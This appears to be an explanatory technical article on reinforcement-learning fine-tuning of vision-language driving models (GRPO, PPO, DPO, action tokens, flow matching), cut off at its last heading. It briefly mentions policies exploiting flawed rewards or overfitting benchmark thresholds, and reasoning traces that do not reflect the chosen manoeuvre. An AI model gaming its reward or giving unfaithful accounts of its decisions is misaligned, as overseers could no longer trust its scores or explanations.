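# Reinforcement learning fine-tuning of vision-language models for driving decisions: reasoning, rewards and evaluation

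## What are these models, and why train them with reinforcement learning?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. Researchers began applying VLMs to autonomous driving around 2023, first to describe traffic scenes and later to plan the car's movements. A VLM that also outputs actions, here a planned path for the car, is called a vision-language-action model (VLA). *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, by Jiang, Huang and colleagues, explains that VLMs appeal to driving researchers because pretraining on huge collections of images and text gives the models commonsense associations, such as between a siren and giving way, that the labels in driving datasets often miss.

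Most of these models learn to drive by copying recorded human driving. Since early 2025, a growing number of research groups and carmakers have added a second stage, reinforcement learning (RL). In this stage, the model produces its own driving plans, a scoring rule grades them, and training makes the higher-scoring plans more likely.

### One scene, from camera to plan

Suppose barricades at roadworks close the left side of a car's lane. In *WorkDrive*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a model for this situation because roadworks alter or remove the cues that driving models rely on, such as lane markings and permanent signs. They found that general-purpose VLMs can detect the cones and barriers but still plan a poor path around them.

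The input differs somewhat between systems. The model in *AlphaDrive* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) takes one image from the front camera and a short text with the car's speed and the next navigation instruction, such as "Go straight for 100m, then turn right". WorkDrive takes three camera frames, 0.4 seconds apart, and the car's last five positions. The model in NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) takes two seconds of video from two forward-facing cameras, the car's recent motion and, optionally, the route.

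The output has up to three parts. It usually starts with a reasoning trace, a sentence or more about the scene and what to do in it. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) includes a trace from Alpamayo-1.5, a later NVIDIA model, that describes a small shift to the right to get past construction barricades on the left of the lane. Next comes a meta-action, a coarse driving decision. WorkDrive has five, from "sharp steer left" through "go straight" to "sharp steer right". AlphaDrive's output ends with the meta-action, which combines a speed and a direction, for example "decelerate, straight". Its vocabulary has no lane changes or nudges, so it could slow down for the barricades but could not specify the small sideways shift needed to pass them.

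The last part is the trajectory, the car's planned positions over the next few seconds. WorkDrive produces 15 points, marked on the camera image. Alpamayo-R1 produces 64 points, a tenth of a second apart, each with a position and a heading. A conventional controller steers the car along these points.

The model generates these parts in order, so the trajectory can depend on the reasoning before it, but may not. The study that includes the barricade trace lists it among cases where the reasoning text does not reflect what led to the manoeuvre.

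### Learning by imitation

A policy is the model seen as a rule that maps what the car observes to what it plans to do. "Barricade on the left, so slow down and keep right" would be a tiny policy. Imitation learning fits the policy to examples of expert driving. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey of the methods that come after this step, write it as

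$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}\big(y_i,\ \pi_\theta(o_i)\big)$$

Here $o_i$ is a recorded observation, $y_i$ is what the human driver did next, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with adjustable weights $\theta$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the policy's answer is from the human's.

For a VLM, this step is usually supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a pretrained model to reproduce example answers. The loss is the negative log-probability that the model assigns to each successive token of the example, where a token is a word, part of a word or coded number.

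Recordings of human driving contain trajectories but no written reasoning, so developers have to get the reasoning elsewhere. For AlphaDrive, GPT-4o wrote the reasoning based on the action the driver actually took. For WorkDrive, GPT-5.2 or an open model wrote it in several steps, then GPT-5.2 graded the results out of ten, and the researchers kept only those that scored eight or more. A model trained on such data learns to imitate a human's driving and another model's explanation of it, and that explanation may be wrong.

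### Where imitation falls short

The main objections concern the difference between open-loop and closed-loop driving. In an open-loop setting, the model answers questions about recorded scenes. Even if it plans to hit the barricades, the next recorded frame still shows the human driver passing them safely. In a closed-loop setting, the model controls the car, on a road or in a simulator. If it steers 30 centimetres too far left, the next image shows the barricades 30 centimetres closer. The central problem in *Beyond Behavior Cloning in Autonomous Driving*, another survey, is that imitation trains a policy open-loop, but the policy must then work closed-loop.

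Small errors therefore compound. Once the car has left the path that the human took, it meets views slightly unlike those in its training data, makes somewhat larger errors there, and strays further. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the classic bound. If the policy picks the wrong action with probability $\epsilon$ at each step, its shortfall against the expert over $H$ steps is at most of the order of

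$$\min\{H,\ \epsilon H^2\}$$

At ten decisions a second, a ten-second approach to the roadworks has $H = 100$. If mistakes stayed isolated, one error per thousand steps would lose about 0.1 steps' worth of reward, but the bound allows a loss of 10 steps' worth. The paper also proves that no imitation algorithm can avoid the squared term in the worst case, even if it can query the expert during training. Real roads may not be the worst case, but the effect appears in practice. In *Safe Imitation Learning on Real-Life Highway Data for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (2021), a simulated car trained by plain imitation drifted out of its lane within a few seconds.

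The car would cope with this if it had learned how to get back, but human driving logs contain few recoveries. Competent drivers seldom drift towards a barricade, so they rarely have to steer away from one at the last moment. Collecting more ordinary driving data adds few such cases.

Even if the car never drifted, two plans could be equally far from the human's trajectory and differ greatly in safety. At our roadworks, a plan half a metre to the right of the human's path might use free space while one half a metre to the left hits the barricades, but a distance-based loss scores them the same. Yang and colleagues give a milder example, in which one of two equally distant trajectories is smooth and the other brakes and accelerates hard for no reason. *DriveDPO* (2025) identifies the same fault in imitation-trained planners, whose trajectories often look human but are potentially unsafe.

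Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to predict the next token. *Alpamayo-R1* points out that when a model writes out its reasoning, this objective doesn't stop it from citing an object that isn't in the scene, or from announcing one manoeuvre and planning another.

Evidence for adding rewards to imitation learning appeared well before VLMs were used for driving. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022) describes a policy trained on more than 100,000 miles of urban driving. Imitation did well in easy situations that the data covered well, but combining it with RL and simple rewards cut failures by over 38% in the most difficult situations.

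### What reinforcement learning changes

A rollout is one answer, or one stretch of simulated driving, sampled from the policy during training. For the roadworks, one rollout might be "slow down, keep right" with its trajectory, and a second might be "go straight" with another. A reward is a number that grades a rollout, say 1 if the planned path clears the barricades and 0 if it hits them. In simplified form, RL looks for weights that achieve

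$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(\tau)\big]-\lambda\,\Omega(\theta)$$

where $\tau$ is a rollout, $R(\tau)$ its reward, and $\Omega$ an optional penalty, with strength $\lambda$, for moving too far from the imitation-trained policy. In the imitation formula the average ran over the human's answers. Here it runs over the policy's own, and the reward can express things that a distance to the human's path leaves out.

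*WorkDrive* applied RL after SFT, using group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to one scene and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The reward checked the format of the answer and whether the announced steering direction matched the curve of the trajectory. The average distance from the human's path fell by 3%, from 11.01 to 10.68 pixels, and the share of plans that ran into an obstacle fell from 11.49% to 7.03%. Jiang and colleagues ran the experiment with four versions of the written reasoning, and this drop in collisions was the largest of the four. With reasoning written by the open model, collisions fell only from 8.39% to 7.43%. RL helped with every version, but part of the largest drop made up for a weaker starting point.

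The setup of RL training determines how many of imitation's faults it can fix. WorkDrive and AlphaDrive both train on recorded scenes, so the model's plans never affect what it sees next. *Alpamayo-R1* argues that RL still brings training closer to deployment, because the model gets feedback on text and trajectories it generated itself, whereas in SFT it always continues from a correct beginning. That is a fair point about errors within a single answer, but this feedback does not address the errors that build up over many successive answers and cause the drift.

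The choice of reward matters as much. *FIRE-VLA* (2026) uses GRPO with a reward of 1/(1 + d), where d is the mean squared distance from the human's trajectory. Although the policy trains on its own rollouts, a plan that is one metre off at every point earns 0.5 whether it is off toward the free side of the lane or toward the barricades.

### Other ways to refine an imitation-trained policy

RL is one of several ways to refine a policy first trained by imitation. Yang and colleagues call any such refinement "post-training" if it uses supervision beyond that of the initial stage, and they sort the methods into four families by the kind of supervision.

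Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher, which may be a larger VLM, an expert planner or a copy of the same policy that is updated more slowly. It works best when the teacher labels situations that result from the student's own actions. If the student drifts towards the barricades in a simulator, for example, the teacher shows how to steer back. Human driving logs lack these recoveries. The teacher must give correct answers even in unusual situations. In most driving systems, it serves mainly to keep RL updates stable.

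Preference-based methods need only a judgement about which of two plans is better. The most common one, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability of the preferred plan relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the original policy. *DriveDPO* builds its pairs by combining similarity to human driving with rule-based safety scores, so a plan that looks human but is unsafe can be the rejected one. Other groups take pairs from moments when a human driver had to take over. The policy learns little from pairs of plans that barely differ in safety or comfort.

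Selection at test time does not change the model's weights. The policy generates several trajectories, and a separate scorer picks the best. This cannot help if every trajectory is bad, and the extra computation has to finish within the fraction of a second available while the car is moving.

RL requires more than a ranking, because someone has to write or train a rule that scores driving quality as a number. That rule can score any plan the policy produces, including plans that no human or teacher ever demonstrated. However, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) warns that training on rewards may fit a policy to the thresholds of a benchmark metric, and that it does not replace closed-loop validation.

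### A short history

Learning to drive by imitation is an old idea. *Rethinking Closed-loop Training for Autonomous Driving* (2023) credits ALVINN, an early neural-network driver, with first using it to steer from camera images. When driving VLMs such as DriveGPT-4 and EMMA appeared in 2023 and 2024, the field still relied mostly on pretrained models and SFT. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a language model whose reasoning it had improved with GRPO, by rewarding answers that a program could check. On 10 March 2025 Jiang and colleagues posted *AlphaDrive*, to their knowledge the first work to combine GRPO-based RL with planning reasoning in driving. Their reasons for choosing GRPO included R1's success and the fact that a traffic scene often has several good answers, which suits a method that compares answers with one another. NVIDIA applied the approach to a full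 VLA with Alpamayo-R1 in November 2025, and it became common during 2026. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models What to See and Where to Look*, follow pretraining and SFT with GRPO, and *GRAVA* (2026) goes from pretraining through light imitation to RL. The carmaker XPeng lists reinforcement learning among the keywords of *XCoT-VLA* (2026), and Xiaomi's car division took part in WorkDrive. In September, *Vision-Language-Action Autonomous Driving Agent with Language-based Memory* (2026) described GRPO as a "prevalent" method for training language-model agents.

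### VLMs that only supply rewards

A related line of research has a confusingly similar name but uses the VLM to provide rewards for a separate driving policy, so that engineers do not have to write and tune reward rules by hand. In *VLM-RL* (2024), the VLM compares the camera image with short descriptions of a desirable and an undesirable situation, and the degree of match becomes the reward for a small policy that learns in a simulator. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) extends this method with a larger VLM that can describe the risks of the current scene. In both papers, the VLM's weights stay fixed.

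The two lines of work overlap, since Alpamayo-R1's training also uses a large model to grade reasoning traces. They differ in which model is trained on the reward. In the systems covered here, it is the vision-language model that plans the drive.

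## How does one training step turn sampled plans into a better policy?

Most of these driving models go through the same two training stages, SFT and then GRPO. *AutoVLA* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2025), from the University of California, Los Angeles, is a well-documented example. It starts from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, an open VLM with three billion parameters. The model receives four recent frames from each of three cameras, the car's speed and acceleration, and a navigation instruction. It outputs reasoning text, which it can skip, and then ten action tokens, special vocabulary entries that each represent half a second of movement.

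### Stage one: copying trajectories and explanations

The trajectories came from driving logs, and a larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, generated the reasoning. Zhou and colleagues gave it the camera images, the car's state and, as a hint, the meta-action the human driver had taken. The model then described the scene, identified the important objects, predicted what other road users would do and explained the decision. The hint reduced nonsensical output, but it also meant that each trace justified a decision the model had already been given.

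This produced about 45,600 traces for nuPlan, a large set of recorded drives, and 7,200 for Waymo's end-to-end driving dataset, which focuses on rare and difficult situations. Human checkers read 3,000 of the traces, found mistakes in 11.2%, and corrected or discarded those. If the unchecked traces had the same error rate, more than 5,000 flawed traces remained in the training data.

Many other examples had a trajectory but no reasoning, so the model learned to answer both ways. The loss for one example was

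$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}=w\,\big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{action}}\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$ is the average negative log-probability over all tokens of the example answer, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{action}}$ is the same average over only the ten action tokens. Without the second term, the plan would contribute little to the loss, because ten action tokens make up about 3% of an answer with 300 tokens of reasoning. The weight $w$ was 40 for examples with reasoning and 1 for the rest.

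### Stage two, and what it added

In the RL stage, Zhou and colleagues scored plans for nuPlan scenes with the NAVSIM benchmark's Predictive Driver Model Score (PDMS), which combines measures of collisions, leaving the road, progress, time to collision and comfort. They subtracted a penalty for long reasoning from this score to get the reward. They froze the part of the network that processes images, trained only a small set of added weights for 6,000 steps, and kept the best checkpoint.

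PDMS rose from 80.54 to 89.11 out of 100 on NAVSIM's test scenes. The time-to-collision score improved most, from 88.06 to 98.04, and progress rose from 75.82 to 81.87. Average runtime fell by two thirds as the model stopped reasoning at length in easy scenes. The reward and the test used the same formula, so one would expect a large gain if the optimisation worked at all.

The Waymo experiment is a harder test of the method because RL rewarded closeness to the human's trajectory, while the evaluation used the Rater Feedback Score, which compares a plan with trajectories that people have graded from 0 to 10. RL raised that score from 7.447 to 7.557. Researchers at the carmaker Li Auto and their academic partners later retrained AutoVLA on Waymo data only, with the rater score itself as the reward. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Huang and colleagues,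 2026) reports that RL then added just 0.043 points, from 6.744 to 6.787, while the researchers' own method added 0.515. They were testing a competitor's model, and they picked each model's best checkpoint on the same 100 driving sequences that they report, which inflates every model's score. Still, AutoVLA's gain from RL on Waymo is small in both papers. Its results in the CARLA simulator don't show the effect of RL, because the model tested there had only been through SFT.

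### Why imitation comes first

RL can make a plan more likely only if the policy sometimes produces it. Before SFT, AutoVLA's base model has never used the 2,048 action tokens, and a random sequence of ten would almost never describe a sensible drive. Nearly every rollout would therefore score close to zero. SFT makes reasonable plans common enough to be sampled, so that RL can reinforce them.

AlphaDrive needs this less because it chooses among a handful of meta-actions in ordinary words, which a pretrained model will sometimes get right. Its planning accuracy was 65.40% with SFT alone, 72.41% with RL alone, and 77.12% with SFT followed by RL. But RL alone was unstable early in training and damaged the reasoning. The RL-only model scored 25.14 on BLEU-4, which measures word overlap with the reference traces, against 37.21 for SFT alone and 43.54 for SFT followed by RL. When Jiang and colleagues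 first tried to add reasoning during RL without a warm-up, the traces omitted things like traffic lights, rambled, and linked cause and effect poorly.

Language-model researchers disagree about how far RL can take a model beyond its starting point. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, found that after RL a maths model's most frequent answer across repeated attempts was right more often, but the chance that at least one attempt was right did not improve. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that base models even overtake their RL-trained versions when both get many attempts. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 maths problems that a model got right only after RL, and found that the original model could solve all of them when given 64 tries at each. In another experiment in the same paper,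 however, 2,000 further steps of RL raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, which the paper counts as a modest but real gain in reasoning.

The driving evidence so far fits the more pessimistic view. Lu and colleagues sampled up to 128 plans per scene from each of four SFT-trained driving models and used the raters' scores to pick the best one. Even then, all four models scored below the human driver's 8.13. SFT therefore has to teach the model to produce good plans without tying it too closely to the one path the human took. In *Devil is in Narrow Policy*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) sampled eight plans per scene from an SFT-trained Qwen2.5-VL, and the endpoints were only 0.20 metres apart on average. At the roadworks, eight plans that close together would probably all clear the barricades or all hit them.

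### The GRPO objective

For each scene $o$, the policy samples a group of $G$ rollouts $\tau_1,\dots,\tau_G$, and the scoring rule gives them rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$. Training then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to increase

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)\Big)\right]$$

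with

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},\qquad \rho_i=\frac{\pi_\theta(\tau_i\mid o)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(\tau_i\mid o)}$$

The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over scenes and sampled groups. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64. AutoVLA's training rewards climbed higher with larger groups, but Lu and colleagues tried groups of 8, 16, 24 and 32 plans and got the best score on held-out scenes with 16.

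The advantage $A_i$ measures how far a rollout scored above or below its group's average, in units of the group's standard deviation. Its sign determines whether the rollout becomes more or less likely, and its size determines by how much.

The ratio $\rho_i$ is the rollout's probability under the current weights divided by its probability under $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$, the version of the policy that produced it. It starts at 1 and can change if training takes several steps on the same group. The clip function limits the benefit of moving the ratio far from 1. With $\epsilon=0.2$, the value Lu and colleagues use, there is no further benefit to raising a good plan's probability by more than 20% or lowering a bad plan's by more than 20%. The minimum keeps this limit one-sided, so the full correction still applies if a bad plan has accidentally become more likely.

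The last term is the KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and here it compares the current policy with $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the policy after SFT. For a sampled rollout, AutoVLA estimates it as

$$\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tau_i\mid o)}{\pi_\theta(\tau_i\mid o)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tau_i\mid o)}{\pi_\theta(\tau_i\mid o)}-1$$

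This estimate is zero when the two policies give the rollout the same probability and positive otherwise. If the current policy has made a rollout twice as likely, the estimate is about 0.19. The weight $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty and is 0.04 in AutoVLA and 0.002 in Lu and colleagues' training. The penalty preserves what the model learned from human driving and limits how far the policy can exploit a flawed reward.

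AutoVLA takes only one step on each group, so the ratio is exactly 1 at that moment and clipping has no effect. Zhou and colleagues therefore leave it out, as does *Learning from Mistakes* (2026), which trains a driving model on moments when a human took over. Apart from the KL penalty, the weights then move in the direction

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}A_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\tau_i\mid o)$$

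where $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\tau_i\mid o)$ is the change in the weights that raises the log-probability of rollout $\tau_i$ fastest. *DeepSeekMath* uses this form to compare training methods. SFT has the same gradient, but with the human's answer in place of the rollout and a constant 1 in place of $A_i$. GRPO thus amounts to imitating the model's own answers, some of them with a negative weight.

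### Four plans at the roadworks

Suppose the policy samples four plans for handling the barricades on the left of the lane, and the scoring rule gives them 0, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9. The mean score is 0.65 and the standard deviation is about 0.38.

| Plan | Reward | Advantage | Probability after one small step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight and hit a barricade | 0 | −1.72 | 25% → 20.9% |
| Brake hard, then pass on the right | 0.8 | 0.40 | 25% → 25.9% |
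| Slow down and keep right | 0.9 | 0.66 | 25% → 26.6% |
| Move right early at a steady speed | 0.9 | 0.66 | 25% → 26.6% |

The last column assumes, for illustration, that the policy can produce only these four plans, that they start with equal probability, and that one step multiplies each probability by $e^{0.1A_i}$ and then rescales them to add up to 100%. The plan that crashes loses about a sixth of its probability. The other three gain, including the one with needless hard braking, because it scored above the group's average. If the other three plans had all scored 0.9, the hard-braking plan would have become less likely.

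A real policy can produce far more than four plans, and they all share the same weights. Making "slow down and keep right" more likely in this scene therefore also changes the probabilities of plans the policy did not sample, and its behaviour in other scenes. This lets the model generalise from the training scenes, but it also means a step can make its behaviour worse elsewhere.

### One name, several formulas

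Papers that report using GRPO do not all optimise the same objective. Chen and colleagues add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero when all the rewards are equal. *FocusDrive* (2026) drops the ratio and multiplies each advantage by the rollout's log-probability averaged over its tokens, so each token in a long answer has less weight in the update.

*Alpamayo-R1* departs further. It takes $A_i=r_i-\bar r$, where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward, without dividing by the standard deviation. It then increases the log-probability of each rollout in proportion to the weight

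$$w_i=\frac{\exp(\alpha A_i)}{\sum_j \exp(\alpha A_j)}$$

where $\alpha$ controls how strongly the best rollouts dominate. With $\alpha=5$, the four plans above get weights of about 0.004, 0.23, 0.38 and 0.38. No weight is ever negative, so the plan that crashes becomes less likely only because the others gain more.

Leaving out the standard deviation matters most when rewards are close together. If four plans score 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, standard GRPO gives the 0.8 plan an advantage of −1.73, about the same as the plan that crashed. Alpamayo-R1's formula, again with $\alpha=5$, gives it a weight of 0.17 and each of the others 0.28, a much milder difference. *NoRD* (2026) provides evidence that such details can determine whether RL works. Its starting model had only weak SFT, on 80,000 NAVSIM examples without reasoning traces. Standard GRPO barely improved it, but Dr. GRPO, a variant that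 does not divide by the standard deviation, taught it sharp turns and lane changes.

### When to use PPO or DPO instead

GRPO's clipped ratio comes from an older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO). The main difference is that PPO gets its comparison level from a second network, called a value network or critic, which is trained to predict the reward the policy will get. The advantage then measures how much better or worse the outcome was than predicted. At the roadworks, a well-trained critic would predict about 0.65 before the model starts its answer, so PPO could learn from a single plan, whereas GRPO needs several.

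The critic takes up memory and has to be accurate. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it is typically as large as the policy. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), PPO keeps three models in memory (the policy, the reference and the critic) and GRPO keeps two, but GRPO usually needs far more samples per prompt. Yang and colleagues find that driving researchers use PPO or similar methods when they already have a learned reward model or a critic. IRL-VLA, for example, trains a small network to predict benchmark scores and then fine-tunes the driving model with PPO, using those predictions as rewards.

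DPO learns from pairs of plans instead of rewards. With $\tau^w$ for the better plan and $\tau^l$ for the worse one, it minimises

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(\tau^w\mid o)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tau^w\mid o)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(\tau^l\mid o)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tau^l\mid o)}\right]\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. At the start both logarithms are zero for every pair. DPO therefore weighs "keep right" against "hit the barricade" no more heavily than "keep right" against "brake hard, then keep right".

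This makes DPO suitable when someone can say which plan is better but not by how much. If a program can score any plan, DPO discards useful information about how far apart the scores are. It also usually learns from a fixed set of pairs, which becomes outdated as the policy changes. *DeepSeekMath* tested a simpler method that trains only on correct answers, once with samples from the initial model and once with fresh samples from the current one. The two versions performed about equally well early in training, but fresh samples gave clearly better results later.

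Jiang and colleagues chose GRPO for AlphaDrive partly because they considered it more stable than PPO and DPO. Their experiments compare GRPO only with SFT, so the evidence for preferring it to PPO and DPO in driving comes largely from its use in language models.

### One score for a whole answer

GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. Working out which parts of an answer raised or lowered its reward is called credit assignment, and *VeriGate* (2026) points out that GRPO has no mechanism for doing this step by step. Suppose the plan that crashed began with a correct sentence, "Barricades on the left, keep right", and steered properly for two seconds before cutting back too soon. The sentence and the good waypoints get the same advantage as the mistake, −1.72. A plan that scored 0.9 might mention a pedestrian who isn't there, and training would make that false sentence more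 likely.

Some of this averages out over enough scenes. Correct observations accompany good plans more often than bad plans, so on balance training makes those observations more likely. But this works only for text that affects the plan. If mentioning the imaginary pedestrian doesn't change the trajectory, a driving reward won't consistently make the mention less likely.

*Alpamayo-R1* scores the reasoning, its agreement with the trajectory, and the trajectory itself, then combines the three scores into one reward per rollout. An accurate explanation can therefore lose probability because the planned path was jerky, which limits the benefit of grading the reasoning separately.

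To give finer credit, training has to score parts of the answer. *DeepSeekMath* used a model to grade each step of a solution, and a token's advantage was the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later ones. This beat using a single score on two maths benchmarks. For questions about spatial relations in images, *SCOUT* (2026) splits the answer into tagged segments, so that the update for the perception text depends mainly on visual accuracy and the update for the analysis depends mainly on logical consistency. It keeps some overlap between these rewards because a model could otherwise perfect its intermediate steps and neglect the final answer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, also covers methods that leave a step out to measure how much it was needed. In driving, Yang and colleagues list AutoDrive-P³, which rewards perception,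 prediction and planning separately.

All of these depend on judging the parts correctly, which is hard even in mathematics. *DeepSeekMath* cites an error rate of about 20% in PRM800K, a dataset in which trained annotators carefully labelled individual solution steps. Driving is harder still because the consequences of a mistake can appear later. A program can find the waypoint at which the car touches the barricade, but if the car was already going too fast two seconds before, the mistake lies in earlier waypoints.

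## In what form should the model answer, and what does a format reward do?

GRPO requires an answer to contain a plan that the scoring rule can evaluate and to have a probability that training can raise or lower. The probability of a text answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, but a car cannot follow a sentence. A car can follow a smooth curve, but a curve has no token probabilities to multiply, so developers have tried several compromises.

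### Words and digits

AlphaDrive's meta-actions are ordinary words, so GRPO applies to them unchanged. But a separate planner must turn "decelerate, straight" into a path, and gentle and hard braking get the same reward if the same word describes both.

Other models write the path out in digits. *Drive-R1* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model to write six waypoints, half a second apart. The pair "(0.15,2.54)" means 15 centimetres to the right and 2.54 metres ahead. This format needs no new vocabulary, and GRPO again applies unchanged. But each coordinate takes several tokens, and the SFT loss does not measure the size of a mistake in metres. Writing 9.54 instead of 2.54 is an error of 7 metres and writing 2.55 is an error of 1 centimetre, yet each gets one digit wrong. A distance-based reward does depend on the size of the error, which is one reason to follow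 SFT with RL.

Zhou and colleagues compared digits with AutoVLA's action tokens, using the same training data from nuPlan and nuScenes, a set of 1,000 recorded urban scenes. Switching from digits to action tokens raised the model's PDMS from 59.24 to 80.54 and cut the time per answer from 9.31 to 3.95 seconds. This gain of about 21 points came before RL and was roughly two and a half times what RL added afterwards.

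### AutoVLA's codebook of movements

Zhou and colleagues built the action tokens by cutting recorded driving into half-second segments and selecting 2,048 of them. To keep the selected segments distinct, they required the car's final outlines in any two to be more than five centimetres apart on average. Each token stores a forward movement, a sideways movement and a change of heading.

For training, a program splits the human's trajectory into half-second pieces and replaces each piece with the nearest token. To turn a plan back into a trajectory, the program starts at the car's current position and applies each token's movement from where the last one ended. At the roadworks, "slow down and keep right" might begin with a token for four metres forward and slightly right, followed by tokens for shorter, straighter movements.

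Because every token comes from a recorded movement, none can make the car jump sideways, but a sequence of tokens can still be physically impossible. If one token covers six metres and the next covers one, the car would have to brake harder than any car can. SFT makes such sequences rare, and a reward for comfort can make them rarer.

### Alpamayo-R1's two decoders

Alpamayo-R1 uses tokens in training and a separate generator on the road. For each of its 64 waypoints, the model predicts an acceleration $a_i$ and a curvature $\kappa_i$, which is how sharply the path bends. Simple equations turn these into speed $v$, heading $\theta$ and position, with $\Delta t=0.1$ seconds:

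$$v_{i+1}=v_i+a_i\,\Delta t,\qquad \theta_{i+1}=\theta_i+\kappa_i v_i\,\Delta t+\tfrac{1}{2}\kappa_i a_i\,\Delta t^2$$

$$x_{i+1}=x_i+\tfrac{\Delta t}{2}\big(v_i\cos\theta_i+v_{i+1}\cos\theta_{i+1}\big)$$

The equation for $y$ is the same with sines. NVIDIA's researchers first tried predicting positions directly and found that sensor noise often disrupted training. Small errors in position imply large errors in acceleration. If a single waypoint lies five centimetres too far forward, it and its neighbours imply a deceleration of 10 m/s², about as hard as a car can brake.

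The range of each value is divided into equal bins, each with its own token, so each value takes one token and a plan takes 128. SFT and GRPO can then treat the reasoning and the plan as one sequence. But producing the plan token by token takes 222 milliseconds on the graphics card that NVIDIA tested, which brings the total time to 312 milliseconds. *Alpamayo-R1* gives 100 milliseconds as the typical limit for real-time driving.

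On the road, the model therefore writes only its reasoning as tokens. A smaller network, the action expert, reads the VLM's internal state and produces the accelerations and curvatures by flow matching, a method that turns random noise into a plan in a few steps. In training, the expert sees a mixture of a real plan $a$ and noise $\epsilon$,

$$a_t=t\,a+(1-t)\,\epsilon,$$

and learns to predict the direction from noise to plan, $a-\epsilon$. When driving, it starts from pure noise at $t=0$ and repeatedly takes a small step in the predicted direction. Five steps take 8.75 milliseconds, and the total falls to 99.

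With this split, GRPO can adjust the probabilities of the token plans, but the car follows the expert's path. Unless developers also retrain the expert, RL affects that path only through the reasoning and the internal state that the expert takes as input.

The researchers also compared flow matching with token-by-token (autoregressive) decoding, in two models of the same size trained on the same data.

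| Measure | Autoregressive | Flow matching |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the human's path, best of six plans | 0.68 m | 0.64 m |
| AlpaSim at-fault score | 0.59 ± 0.17 | 1.27 ± 0.34 |
| Plans with comfortable accelerations | 44% | 97% |

AlpaSim is a closed-loop simulator, and its at-fault score is the average number of kilometres between events in which the car leaves the road or causes a close encounter. The score roughly doubled, although the distance from the human's path improved by only 5%. To keep the autoregressive model fast, the researchers had it describe the whole path with six learned tokens instead of using the 128-token version. The flow-matching model also had the advantage of planning in accelerations and curvatures, which may account for part of the gain in comfort. The result favours the complete design over a compact token decoder, but it does not isolate the effect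 of flow matching.

### Reinforcing a generator that has no tokens

Training the generator itself with RL is difficult because GRPO needs the probability of the finished plan to compute its ratio $\rho_i$, and this probability is generally intractable to calculate under flow matching. Once flow matching has drawn its starting noise, every later step is fixed, so the plan's probability depends on how the whole process stretches and squeezes the space of possible plans. *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Flow-Matching Policies for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) recomputes the flow-matching loss on the same sample after an update and uses the change in loss as a substitute for the ratio.

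Flow-GRPO, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2025, makes the steps themselves random. As *Outcome-Balanced PPO and Policy-Induced Flow Rectification for Flow-Based VLA Policies* (2026) explains, it adds noise during generation and adjusts the movement so that the overall distribution at each stage stays the same. Each step then has a bell-shaped distribution around a mean $\mu_\theta$ that the network determines. With $x_k$ for the partly formed plan after $k$ steps and $\sigma_k$ for the amount of noise,

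$$\log\pi_\theta(x_{k+1}\mid x_k,o)=-\frac{\lVert x_{k+1}-\mu_\theta(x_k,o)\rVert^2}{2\sigma_k^2}+\text{constant}$$

This is easy to calculate, and multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the probability of the whole sequence. If a plan scores above its group's average, training moves each mean towards the step the generator took. The added noise also makes the generator try more varied plans. According to *JKO-GRPO* (2026), which applies the method to robots, the reward applies only to the completed action, so every step shares one score, just as every token in a written answer does.

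Driving researchers have begun to use related designs. *AUGUstus* (2026) uses one group-relative advantage for both the written reasoning and the continuous trajectory, but a different form of the GRPO update for each. *WAM-Flow* (2025) still outputs tokens, but it starts with a random token for each coordinate and refines them all in parallel instead of writing them from left to right. The model is then trained using GRPO with feedback from a simulator.

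### What a format reward checks

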